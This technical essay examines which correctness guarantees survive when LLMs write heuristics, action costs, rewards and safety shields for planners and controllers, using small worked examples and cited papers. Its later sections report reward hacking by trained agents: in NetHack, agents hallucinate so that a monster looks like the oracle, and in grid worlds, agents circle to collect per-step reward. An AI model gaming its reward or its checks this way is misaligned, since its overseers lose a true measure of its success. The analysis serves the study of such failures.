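The planner's open list holds the states it has reached but not yet expanded. To expand a state, the planner applies every legal action to it. It uses the heuristic h only to choose which state to expand next. Greedy best-first search picks the state with the lowest h, while A* picks the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost of the cheapest path found so far to that state.

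Every plan the planner returns is valid, whatever the heuristic h, because the planner's own code applies the actions and tests for the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp rely on this argument in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), where LLMs write the heuristics in Python. Plans that an LLM writes directly are not guaranteed to be valid.

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to LLM-written policies that run without search. If the program proposes an illegal action, wrapper code substitutes a random legal one, and the planner returns the action sequence only if it reaches a goal. Every returned plan is therefore valid, but completeness is not guaranteed because the policy may run forever without reaching a goal.

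Both arguments assume that the LLM's program can only return a number or an action. A program that runs inside the planner might also alter the planner's record of the current state, but a designer can prevent this by giving the program a copy of the record.

### Finding a plan when one exists

Greedy best-first search is complete on a finite state space for any heuristic, provided that the planner eventually expands every state it generates. A bad heuristic therefore only delays the plan, but the delay can be too long for the guarantee to be useful in practice. In experiments by Corrêa and colleagues with a limit of 30 minutes per task, the search solved 120 of 720 test tasks with an uninformative heuristic and 373 with heuristics written by the LLM DeepSeek R1.

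The proviso fails when the planner discards states. A heuristic may return infinity to mark a state from which no plan exists, and many planners then drop that state. Suppose every route to the goal passes through one doorway and the heuristic wrongly returns infinity there. The planner drops the doorway, searches all the other states it can reach and reports that the task has no plan. A user can't distinguish this report from a correct one about an unsolvable task.

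Planning researchers call a heuristic safe if it returns infinity only for real dead ends. Corrêa and colleagues remind the LLM in their prompt to keep values finite for solvable states, but the LLM can ignore the reminder. Chen and colleagues enforce safety with a wrapper that replaces infinity with a large constant, which restores completeness for any LLM-written heuristic on a finite state space. The planner then no longer discards real dead ends, so it may waste time on them.

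The planner described in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) prunes a state when one of its heuristics returns infinity, even though that heuristic occasionally does so for solvable states. If every remaining state looks like a dead end, the planner checks them with a slower, sound test. It reports failure only if the test confirms that they are all dead ends, and otherwise restarts with a different heuristic.

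A third option is to prove that the pruning rule never discards a solvable state. *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate* (2023) gives a hand-written rule of this kind for a puzzle in which the triangles in a square set how many of its edges the path must use. The rule discards any partial path that already uses too many edges of some square, because such a path can't lead to a solution. A learned rule also preserves completeness if it never discards a solvable state, but someone has to prove that it doesn't.

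Some planners, such as hill climbing, don't keep a list. Hill climbing moves to any successor with a lower h and stops if there is none, so its completeness depends entirely on the heuristic. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) have an LLM aim for a direct heuristic, meaning one where every state reachable from the start by strictly improving moves is a goal or has another strictly improving move. With such a heuristic, hill climbing must reach a goal in a finite state space, because h falls at every step and the search never revisits a state.

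### One overestimate

A wrong heuristic value, even a finite one, can make A* miss the best plan. Suppose two routes lead from a start S to a goal G, one through town A and the other through town B. The road from S to A costs 1 and the road from A to G costs 2, while the road from S to B costs 2 and the road from B to G costs 3. The best route therefore goes through A and costs 3. Suppose also that h(B) = 3 and h(G) = 0, which are both exact, and that h(A) is either the correct value of 2 or an overestimate of 5.

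| Step | With h(A) = 2 | With h(A) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand S | A has f = 1 + 2 = 3, B has f = 2 + 3 = 5 | A has f = 1 + 5 = 6, B has f = 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Expand the town with the lower f | A, which adds G with f = 3 | B, which adds G with f = 5 |
| Pick the lowest f again | G, at a cost of 3 | G, at a cost of 5 |

The proof in Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), the paper that introduced A*, pinpoints what went wrong. Until A* stops, its open list always contains some state n on a cheapest route that it has reached at the lowest possible cost, g*(n). Let h*(n) be the true remaining cost and C* the cost of the best plan. If h never overestimates, then

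f(n) = g*(n) + h(n) ≤ g*(n) + h*(n) = C*.

A* always picks the state with the lowest f, so it can't pick a goal state that costs more than C* while n is waiting. In the example, n is A, and the overestimate raises its f to 6, above the cost of the worse route.

A smaller overestimate, such as h(A) = 3, does no harm here, because f(A) is 4 and A still comes first. The output doesn't show which case occurred. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) warns that A* can lose its optimality guarantee in this way when its heuristic depends on an LLM's output.

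A weaker guarantee would hold if the error had a proven limit. *Relaxed Models* (Stein and Lettmann, 2020), a set of lecture slides, gives a 1974 result that if h never overestimates by more than e, the plan costs at most C* + e. In the example, e is 3 and the loss is 2. If h is at most w times the true remaining cost everywhere, the plan costs at most wC*. This follows from the slides' theorem on weighted A*, which deliberately multiplies an admissible heuristic by w to find a plan sooner. If the LLM wrongly returns infinity for A, neither limit applies, and A* takes the route through B whatever it costs.

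No simple wrapper can make an arbitrary heuristic admissible and still useful. Taking the minimum of the LLM's heuristic and a trusted admissible one gives a result that never overestimates, but it is also never higher than the trusted heuristic, so the LLM's contribution can't rule out any additional states. Taking the maximum could help the search, but the result is admissible only if the LLM's heuristic is.

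### Consistency

Admissibility is hard to check directly because it compares h(s) with the cheapest of all plans from s. Two local conditions are enough. The heuristic must be 0 at every goal state, and it must be consistent, which means that for every action a leading from s to s',

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s'), or equivalently c(a) + h(s') − h(s) ≥ 0.

To prove that these conditions imply admissibility, take any plan from s₀ to a goal state sₙ and add up the second inequality over its actions. As with potential-based shaping, the heuristic values in between cancel, leaving

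cost of the plan + h(sₙ) − h(s₀) ≥ 0.

Since h(sₙ) = 0, h(s₀) is at most the cost of the plan. This holds for every plan from s₀, including an optimal one, so h never overestimates the remaining cost. If s₀ has no plan, the remaining cost is infinite, so h can't exceed it.

Straight-line distance on a road map satisfies both conditions, because driving to the next town can't bring the destination closer by more than the length of the road. Each check involves only one action, so it is well suited to formal proof. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) have an LLM write a heuristic and a machine-checked proof that it satisfies both conditions. Tests on sample tasks can reveal that a heuristic is inconsistent, but they can't establish that it is consistent for every task in a domain.

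Consistency also matters for implementations of A* that never reopen an expanded state, a common shortcut. In the 1968 proof, A* can reopen a state if it later finds a lower-cost path there. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* points out that a consistent heuristic makes reopening unnecessary. Without consistency, an implementation that never reopens states can return a suboptimal plan even if h is admissible.

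Suppose the roads S–A and A–B each have length 1, and S–B and B–G each have length 3, so the shortest route from S to G has length 5. Let h(A) = 4, which is exact, and h(B) = 0. After expanding S, the planner has f(A) = 5 and f(B) = 3, so it expands B first, using the path of length 3. When it later expands A, it finds a path to B of length 2 but discards it, and returns a route of length 6.

The same values can arise when someone changes the prompt during a search. With the first prompt, the model might return 0 for every state, and with the second, the exact remaining cost. Both heuristics are consistent, but if the planner scores B with the first and A with the second, it again returns the route that costs 6. In *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics*, Christen, Pommerening and colleagues (2025) point out that the classic proofs assume a heuristic that doesn't change,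 and that several planners with changing heuristics have relied on those proofs anyway. With reopening, the 1968 argument still works if every score the planner stores is admissible.

### Focal search

Focal search, which Judea Pearl and Jin Kim introduced in 1982, lets an arbitrary LLM-written score guide the search without giving up a bound on cost. It uses two heuristics. A trusted, admissible h determines which states are eligible, and any other function d determines which eligible state comes next. If f_min is the lowest f = g + h on the open list, the eligible states are those with

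f(n) ≤ w · f_min.

Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Focal Search*, give the proof in one line. The planner returns a goal state only if it is eligible, and h is 0 there, so

cost of the plan = f(goal) ≤ w · f_min ≤ w · C*.

The last step uses the argument from A*. The open list always contains a state on an optimal path with f at most C*, so f_min can't exceed C*. The proof requires nonnegative action costs, an admissible h and reopening, but it doesn't depend on d. The LLM can therefore supply d, and the proof still holds if d is wrong or changes during the search.

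In the first road example, suppose h gives the exact values and d gives the LLM's bad scores, 5 for A and 3 for B, and the planner expands the eligible node with the lowest d first. After it expands S, f(A) = 3 and f(B) = 5. With w = 1.5 the limit is 4.5, so only A is eligible and the planner finds the best route despite the bad scores. With w = 2 the limit is 6, so both are eligible, and the planner expands B first and returns the route that costs 5, which is within twice the optimum.

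The planner also produces a certificate that doesn't require knowing C*. When it returns the route through B, A is still unexpanded with f = 3, so no plan can cost less than 3. The returned plan therefore costs at most 5/3 of the optimum, which is better than the factor of 2 the designer asked for. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes focal search as returning both the plan's cost and this lower bound.

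The function d need not estimate cost, so it can rank candidates by some other preference. Tang and colleagues plan routes for many warehouse robots and order the candidates by the number of collisions. Araneda, Greco and Baier (2021), in *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search*, order them using a neural network's predictions of the best action. They calculate that a policy that picks the right move 95% of the time would complete an optimal 50-move solution to a sliding-tile puzzle with probability 0.077. Following such a policy directly gives no guarantee on the plan's cost, but using it to order candidates in focal search keeps the cost within a factor w of optimal.

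A bad d can still slow the planner greatly. The planner can't return a plan until f_min reaches C*/w, and a misleading d may make it expand many states that don't raise f_min. Vu Duc and colleagues reduce the problem by expanding a state with the lowest f at randomly chosen steps, about 30% of them in their main experiments. Both kinds of step pick eligible states, so the bound still holds. Over seven values of w, this raised the share of sliding-tile puzzles solved from 44.3% to 83.6%. On a pancake-sorting task where d already worked well, it increased the number of expansions from 147 to 177.

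If the LLM returns infinity for d, the code must put that state last rather than discard it, because it might be the state on the optimal path whose presence keeps f_min at or below C*.

### When the LLM changes the costs

An LLM can also change the costs of the actions, for example by adding a penalty for rough roads. The planner then finds the best plan for the new cost c' instead of the true cost c. Suppose that for every action

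c ≤ c' ≤ βc.

Let π' be the best plan under c' and π* the best under c. Then

c(π') ≤ c'(π') ≤ c'(π*) ≤ β · c(π*).

The first and last steps use the assumed relation, and the middle one holds because π' is optimal for c'. The amended plan therefore costs at most β times the true optimum. If the LLM doubles both costs on the route through A and leaves the others unchanged, that route costs 6 under c'. The planner then chooses the route through B, which costs 5. The true optimum is 3, so the chosen route is within the permitted factor of 2.

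The factor depends only on the ratio of the two limits. If c' is always between half and twice the true cost, the factor is 4. *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action Costs* (Weiss and Kaminka, 2022) proves a more general version for cost estimators that return a lower and an upper limit for each action. The planner minimises the total of the lower limits, and the factor is the plan's total upper limit divided by its total lower limit. This can be much tighter than the worst ratio for a single action. If nine actions in a plan have a known cost of 1 and the tenth costs between 1 and 3, the factor is 12/10, or 1.2, rather than 3.

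The limits have to be correct, however, and an LLM's estimate doesn't come with any. Weiss and Kaminka describe a standard benchmark that uses road length as the cost of driving, while a real trucking company also considers freight weight, driving time, emissions and insurance. Without a proven relation between c' and c, the chosen plan's true cost can be arbitrarily high. If the LLM writes 0 for the road from B to G, the route through B costs 2 under c', and the planner correctly proves that no other route has a lower c' cost. The route's true cost is 5, and it would be 1,002 if the road from B to G really cost 1,000. A designer who still has c can recompute the plan's cost and notice the difference, but that alone doesn't show how much cheaper the best plan would have been.

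A new cost function can also invalidate an old heuristic. If c' is never lower than c, a heuristic admissible for c remains admissible. But if the LLM halves the cost of motorways, straight-line distance may overestimate the remaining cost, and A* may no longer find the best plan even for c'. Where both assumptions hold, focal search with factor w on the amended costs returns a plan that costs at most wβ times the true optimum.

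### Guarantees about a model

All three guarantees apply to the planning model, which consists of actions, an initial state, a goal and costs. They don't cover whether the model fits the world, so Chen and colleagues call their policies sound relative to the PDDL domain. While developing *LeanPlan*, Pereira and colleagues found a competition task whose initial state listed the same floor tile as both clear and occupied by a robot, so a plan could have driven a second robot onto that tile and still been valid.

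## Counterexamples: parts that are sound alone and fail together

An engineer might add a learned or LLM-written controller to a verified one by averaging their outputs, but the average can be unstable even if both controllers are stable. Some other guarantees combine predictably, as when a planner's two loss factors, w and β, multiply.

### Averaging two controllers

A controller reads the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pole, and picks an input, such as a force. It is stabilizing if it brings the state to a target, written 0, from any starting state. When the system and the controller are both linear, each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix F. The controller is then stabilizing exactly when the spectral radius of F, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

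In *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove that, for almost any linear controller and any fixed weights, there is a second linear controller that is stabilizing alone but makes the weighted average unstable. The result applies to systems with at least two state variables and an independent input for each. Their theorem statement excludes only a first controller that sends every state to zero in one step, but their proof excludes any first controller that multiplies all states by the same number at each step. The wider exclusion is necessary because, when that number is between −1 and 1, averaging with any stabilizing controller keeps every eigenvalue in the stable range.

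For an example, let the state be two numbers, p and q. F₁ has rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), and F₂ has rows (0.5, 0) and (4, 0.5). One step then gives

first controller: p' = 0.5p + 4q, q' = 0.5q

second controller: p' = 0.5p, q' = 4p + 0.5q

average: p' = 0.5p + 2q, q' = 2p + 0.5q.

Both controllers have a spectral radius of 0.5. The first amplifies q into p, but p never feeds back into q. Starting from p = 0 and q = 1, the next five values of p are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.25, and p then continues to shrink toward 0. Under the average of the two controllers, each number amplifies the other, and the average has an eigenvalue of 2.5. Starting from p = q = 1, both numbers therefore grow to 2.5 after one step and 6.25 after two.

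The combination can be unstable even with unequal weights. If the second controller has weight λ, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + 4√(λ(1 − λ)), which exceeds 1 once λ is above about 0.016. With a weight of 2%, the state eventually grows by about 6% per step, slowly enough that a short test could miss it.

Alternating between the controllers is worse. Starting again from p = 0 and q = 1, the state becomes (4, 0.5), then (2, 16.25), then (66, 8.125), and in the long run every two steps multiply it by about 16.5. By the criterion in *Polytope Lyapunov functions for stable and for stabilizable LSS* (2014), a system that may switch freely among matrices is stable if and only if their joint spectral radius is below 1. The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth factor per step that any order of the matrices can produce, and here it is at least √16.5, or about 4.06.

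Slower switching restores stability. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits Morse and Hespanha with the concept of dwell time, a minimum time between switches. In the example, a dwell time of six steps is enough, because running either controller for six or more consecutive steps shrinks the state to at most about 0.75 of its previous length. Switching every five steps is still unstable. Hespanha and Morse also proved that engineers can switch safely among stabilizing controllers of a linear system if the controllers have suitable internal designs. But Li and colleagues point out that such results need every controller to be linear, which rules out most neural networks and much of the code an LLM might write.

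### A weight that only falls

Their own remedy is an adaptive weight. The system has a known linear part and an unknown nonlinear remainder, and engineers use the known part to design a stabilizing controller. The input at step t is

λ_t × (learned policy's input) + (1 − λ_t) × (model-based controller's input).

The weight λ_t starts at 1 and falls by at least a fixed amount α at every step until it reaches 0, unless the state reaches the target first. With α = 0.05, the learned policy has no influence after 20 steps.

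If the learned policy is bad, the state still converges to the target at an exponential rate, provided that the unknown remainder is small enough for the model-based controller to handle. But the bound on the state before it converges can be very loose. Suppose that, ignoring constant factors, the bound doubles at each step while the learned policy has influence and shrinks by 10% per step afterwards. After 20 steps of influence, the state could be a million times its original size, and it could take another 132 steps to return to that size. The system is stable in the theorem's sense, but a state that large could destroy it before it converges.

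If the learned policy is close to optimal and the unknown remainder is small, the total cost is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest cost achievable with hindsight. One part of that multiple is (1 − λ) times the model-based controller's bound, where λ is the final weight. A real system rarely reaches its target exactly, so λ will usually be 0 and this part will count in full. The theorem therefore bounds the total cost but doesn't guarantee the learned policy's own performance.

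Li and colleagues tested the method on electric-vehicle charging with a policy trained on data from May to August 2019. On later pre-pandemic data, which the learned policy still fitted, it earned an average reward of 1,602 alone, and the adaptive combination earned 7% less (1,489). By mid-2021, working from home had changed arrival times and the learned policy no longer fitted the data. It earned 1,540 alone, and the combination earned 27% more (1,951). The theorem doesn't guarantee these results, because the charging problem violates one of its assumptions.

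### Two shields with no action in common

Safety rules can also fail in combination. Suppose a robot at a junction can take a left or a right corridor and can't turn back. The left corridor ends at two doors, one to a room with a wet floor and one to a room full of people. The right corridor ends at an empty, dry room. Rule 1 forbids the wet room and rule 2 forbids the crowded one. An engineer computes a shield for each rule.

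| Shield | Allowed at the junction | Allowed at the end of the left corridor |
|---|---|---|
| For rule 1 | left, right | crowded room |
| For rule 2 | left, right | wet room |
| Both shields together | left, right | nothing |
| One shield for both rules | right | (never reached) |

Each shield is correct for its own rule. Rule 1's shield allows the left corridor because the crowded room satisfies rule 1, and rule 2's shield allows it because the wet room satisfies rule 2. Each shield's proof guarantees that some safe action remains in every winning state, but that action may differ between the two shields. A shield computed for the conjunction of the rules forbids both rooms from the start, which leaves the left corridor with no safe exit, so the shield blocks the corridor at the junction.

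Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, allow two shields to be combined only if they share at least one allowed action in every state. Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues (2022) note that new properties may arise as a system gains capabilities, which is a practical reason to want separate monitors despite this restriction.

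Comparing rules one event at a time doesn't find this problem. *VEPA* (2026), which maintains guardrail rules for LLM agents, defines a conflict as two rules that give opposite decisions on the same event. The robot's rules pass that test because neither requires an event that the other forbids.

In control theory, each rule often becomes a linear inequality on the input u, and the filter needs one u that satisfies them all. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, state that no such u exists if and only if some positively weighted sum of the inequalities cancels u and leaves a false statement. For example, u − 1 ≥ 0 and −u − 1 ≥ 0 add up to −2 ≥ 0. Cohen et al. also prove that upper and lower limits on several outputs can always be satisfied together if the inputs can steer each output independently. This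 result assumes unlimited inputs, but a real motor may be too weak to supply the u that satisfies every inequality. *SafeSpace* (2026) requires the shared input to lie within the permitted range.

### When a new rule makes the specification impossible

Sometimes no shield can enforce all the rules together. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) describes a traffic light with two rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, and both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. One shield can enforce both rules, since red on both roads satisfies them. If an LLM adds the rule that at least one road always has green, no output satisfies all three rules when an emergency vehicle approaches. The specification is then unrealizable, which means no controller can satisfy it under every environment behaviour that it permits.

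Synthesis software reports this error before anyone installs the controller. But an engineer, or an LLM told to remove the error, can do so by assuming that emergency vehicles never come. The software then finds a controller with a correct proof, although the proof stops applying when an emergency vehicle arrives.

In a standard benchmark, a mine pump must run after high water and must be off after methane, because pumping in methane risks an explosion. The specification is realizable because it assumes that high water and methane never coincide. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses this benchmark to test automatic repair. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL in which a specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees".

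The repair happens during operation. When a monitor detects a broken assumption, the system pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what just happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether the original guarantees are still achievable. If they aren't, it returns a strategy the environment could use to force a violation, and the learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees until a controller can meet them.

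In the mine, the pump rule becomes "run after high water unless there is methane". The repaired controller lets the water stand as long as methane persists. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted high water always to clear eventually, which is impossible if methane never leaves, so they had to assume that two consecutive methane-free steps keep recurring.

The theorem guarantees that the repaired specification is realizable and consistent with the observed run, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stronger than before. It doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken. Making the methane rule apply only when the water is low would also meet these conditions, but the resulting controller would run the pump when methane is present. Someone who knows the mine has to rank the two rules in advance.

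The experiments measured success against the repaired rules. A learner with the adaptive shield met them in every evaluation. Another learner had a fixed shield that enforced both original rules but allowed any action when none satisfied both. It succeeded throughout training but failed every evaluation, where the assumption no longer held. Two budget-based learners also complied fully in training but succeeded in only about 1% of evaluations.

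In the game Seaquest, the broken assumption was about how fast the submarine uses oxygen. The repair kept the rule that oxygen never runs out and dropped some obligations to reach divers at certain depths. This worked because the submarine could still surface when the monitor detected the change. If it had been too deep to surface, the only realizable repair would have been to weaken the oxygen rule.

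### Contracts between agents

Whether an agent's action is safe can depend on what other agents do. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give a minimal example in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. The team does best with (1, 0). If each agent's shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the partner does, both agents must choose 0, and the team can't reach its best outcome. If each shield allows any action that is safe for at least one choice by the partner, both agents may choose 1, which is unsafe.

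*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for capabilities. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together if it requires two abilities. For example, if one agent can read a private file and the other can send messages, together they may be able to leak the file. The paper concludes that validating each component individually doesn't formally guarantee that the whole system is safe. This is true when each check ignores the other components, but a check can take them into account.

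In an assume-guarantee contract, each agent promises to satisfy a local rule and may assume that the others keep their promises. This reasoning can be circular. Suppose each of two agents promises that the joint choice (1, 1) will never happen and assumes that its partner will prevent it. Each promise follows from the other, yet both agents may choose 1.

Brorholt and colleagues prevent this by putting the agents in order. The first may assume nothing, and each later agent may assume only what earlier ones guarantee. They apply this to a line of cars that must keep a safe distance. No shield exists for one car alone, because the car can't prevent the one behind from hitting it, and a crash would leave it unable to control its distance to the car in front. Starting at the back, each car guarantees that it won't hit the car in front, so the car in front can rely on that. Computing a shield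 for one car took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield served all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. A joint shield for only two controlled cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours.

Adalat and colleagues allow mutual assumptions but check all promises together. The promises must jointly imply the global safety rule. There must also be a set W of states, containing the start, in which no promise is broken and the following closure condition holds:

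in every state of W, each agent i has a non-empty set Rⁱ of allowed actions, and every combination of actions from R¹, …, Rⁿ leads only to states in W.

The algorithm finds W by repeatedly removing states that fail the condition, as it does for a single shield, and the same induction proves safety. In the example, the sets {0, 1} and {0, 1} fail because together they allow the joint action (1, 1). If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, the sets become {0, 1} and {0}, which pass, and the team can reach its best outcome.

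The closure condition doesn't depend on who wrote the promises. An LLM could propose them, and a bad proposal would fail the check as long as the model of the environment is right. In the largest test environments, a search through up to 12,001 contracts found as many as 390 that passed.

The guarantee also requires all agents to use shields from the same contract. A second valid contract might have agent 1 always choose 0 and leave agent 2 free. If agent 2 switches to that contract while agent 1 still uses the first, both may choose 1. Adalat and colleagues therefore permit switches only between episodes. Combining safe permissions is unsafe here even when no risk is allowed, whereas the joins of single-agent shields that Heck and colleagues studied fail only when the safety limit permits some risk.

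### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if the system stops or reports an error, and silent if it continues as if the guarantee still held. Combining reward terms can cause a silent failure. In the column, looping is worthwhile only if the bonus for entering the middle cell exceeds 0.19. Two LLM-written terms that each add 0.1 are therefore harmless separately, but together they add 0.2, and the best policy from the lowest inner cell is to loop forever. Potential-based terms don't have this problem, because the shaping terms for Φ₁ and Φ₂ sum to the shaping term for Φ₁ + Φ₂.

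| Combination | Result | How the failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with no common action | No permitted action | Loud, if the shield stops |
| Guarantees that no controller can meet | No solution | Loud, before deployment |
| Promises that fail the closure condition | No certificate | Loud, before deployment |
| A guarantee and a false assumption | The proof no longer applies | Silent, unless something monitors the assumption |
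| Two stabilizing controllers, averaged | The state grows | Silent until somebody analyses or runs the combination |
| Two harmless bonuses | The best policy changes | Silent, unless somebody measures R separately |

Fixed penalties belong with the silent failures, since a second penalty can make training choose a policy that breaks the first budget.

Software can expose failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Soteria* (2026), a runtime for LLM agents, relies on contracts that describe what each tool does. If a tool is supposed to cancel a reservation but returns one that isn't marked as cancelled, the system halts, because its proofs relied on a false contract.

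The reverse also happens if the robot's two shields run one after the other at the end of the left corridor. The first shield replaces any choice with the crowded room, and the second replaces that with the wet room. The robot enters the wet room, and the second shield's log records a correct intervention.

A rule can deadlock an agent completely and still get a perfect score on a test that counts only blocked attacks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls. An instruction to authenticate users first yielded a candidate rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the only two tools that could authenticate anyone. The system's static check caught the rule by looking for rules that block the tools needed to satisfy them.

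## Experiments with LLM-written rewards and costs

Two bonuses of 0.1 in the column are harmful only when combined. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reported what looks like the same failure in a full-sized game, where nobody could have found it by arithmetic. Agents trained on either the game's own task reward or a reward learned from an LLM's preferences did nothing objectionable, but agents trained on the sum of the two learned to tamper with their own perception.

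### A hallucinated oracle

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and hundreds of kinds of monster. About 10% to 20% of its screens show a short message such as "The door opens." The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compared 500,000 pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. A small network learned a score r from these choices. After setting the lower half of the scores to zero, Klissarov and colleagues paid the agent

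r / N³

for each message, where N counts how often that message has appeared in the current episode. The agent trained on a weighted sum of this reward and the game's.

Dividing by N³ is a practical guard against loops, because an agent that keeps triggering the same message collects at most 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, or about 1.2, times the first reward. Without the division, agents fell into endless loops, pursuing armour and weapons that their set of actions didn't let them use. The division limits this problem but doesn't restore policy invariance. If the column's bonus of 0.5 for entering the middle cell were also divided by N³, the best policy from the lowest inner cell would collect it once and then finish. Its shaped return would be 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, while its task return would fall from 1 to 0.81.

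Agents trained only on the LLM's reward scored more points than agents trained on the score itself. They killed their pet in 33% of games, while the score-trained agents, which gain points by doing so, killed theirs in 99%.

The problem appeared in the oracle task, which gives a reward of 50 for standing next to a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no progress. Agents trained on the sum succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. Then they stayed near another monster without attacking it until it appeared to them as the oracle. D'Oro explains in a post about the finding that this counted as success because the task's code only checks whether the oracle's symbol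 is displayed in a cell near the agent's.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". That describes what happened in training, but the task reward already contained the error, because it gives 50 points for a hallucinated oracle even without the LLM's reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone lacked the skills to exploit this error, and the LLM's reward taught them those skills. A potential-based reward could have done the same. The shaping theorem would then have preserved the hallucinating policy's rank under R, because it preserves R's ranking of policies even where that ranking is mistaken.

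Measuring R separately exposes the looping agent in the column, but it doesn't help here because the false success showed up in R itself. Klissarov and colleagues found the trick by watching the agents play. They then changed R so that reaching the oracle counts only when the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained on the new sum still solved the task, though less often.

Rewording the LLM's prompt also removed the effect. The second prompt asked for much the same comparison, but it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. Agents trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. Results on the score-maximising task did not differ significantly between the two prompts. D'Oro infers that engineers may barely be able to predict which behaviour such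 a system will learn. The experiment shows that wording can matter, but two prompts are far too few to estimate how often it does.

### Reward programs that pay for the wrong thing

Motif's reward came from a network trained on an LLM's choices. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards that an LLM writes directly as Python code. The main tests were nine grid worlds in which success usually requires several steps in order, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward program, and PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained an agent on it. In a second version, the agent trained for 500 episodes, software checked for signs of a faulty reward, and Haiku then revised the program, up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

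| Task | No added reward | One LLM program | After revisions | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two tasks, the agent did better without the LLM's help.

One of the most damaging faults was reward flooding, as Wang and colleagues call it. One program for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, collecting a high reward but reaching the goal in only about 5% of episodes. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 at every step adds up to as much as 2, more than a goal reward of 1. Another common fault was misreading the environment's interface, for example by assigning the wrong numbers to actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide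 the agent.

Wang and colleagues state that these rewards have no policy-invariance guarantee because they need not be potential-based. They add that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which route is best, as the single detour in the column does.

Their main test for flooding automates the advice to measure R separately. It raises a warning if the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. The test needs a task with a clear success signal. Two simulated running tasks have none, so the software recorded a success rate of zero and rewards of about 2,000, and raised the warning every time. The LLM responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The test can also misfire in the grid worlds. In a comparison with only three runs, switching it off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

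It's unclear how much of the repair came from diagnosing each program. When the LLM received only the numbers and a request for something better, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common mistakes, still without a diagnosis, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%, which were not statistically distinguishable from the full method's results. Wang and colleagues then gave three LLMs a complete description of the interface and the list of mistakes from the start. On KeyCorridor, revision raised Claude Opus 5's average from 84.2% to 99.9% and lowered Haiku's from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences they tested was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so much of the success may come from a good initial prompt.

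In another experiment, they trained agents on every combination of five reward programs and five random seeds. On DoorKey, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an interval from 66% to 100%. Ten training runs on one program therefore provide little more evidence about LLM-written programs in general than a single run does.

One bad program proves that an LLM can write bad programs, and a large sample shows how often it does so with that model, prompt and task. A clean record proves much less. If n independently written programs all work, the 95% upper limit on the share that would fail is

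1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 45% for five programs and 26% for ten. Even this limit lapses when somebody changes the prompt, as the two versions of Motif show.

An added reward can also appear to help or hurt depending on the baseline. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, rewarded agents in Montezuma's Revenge for following written instructions. The reward helped agents that used PPO alone, which struggled in all three test rooms, but it slowed learning relative to an agent that already explored well. They attribute this to rewards for partial matches, such as approaching a tree when the instruction is to cut it down. In their analysis, the useful part of each policy update is proportional to the difference in return between successful runs and partially matching ones, so rewarding a partial match shrinks the useful part.

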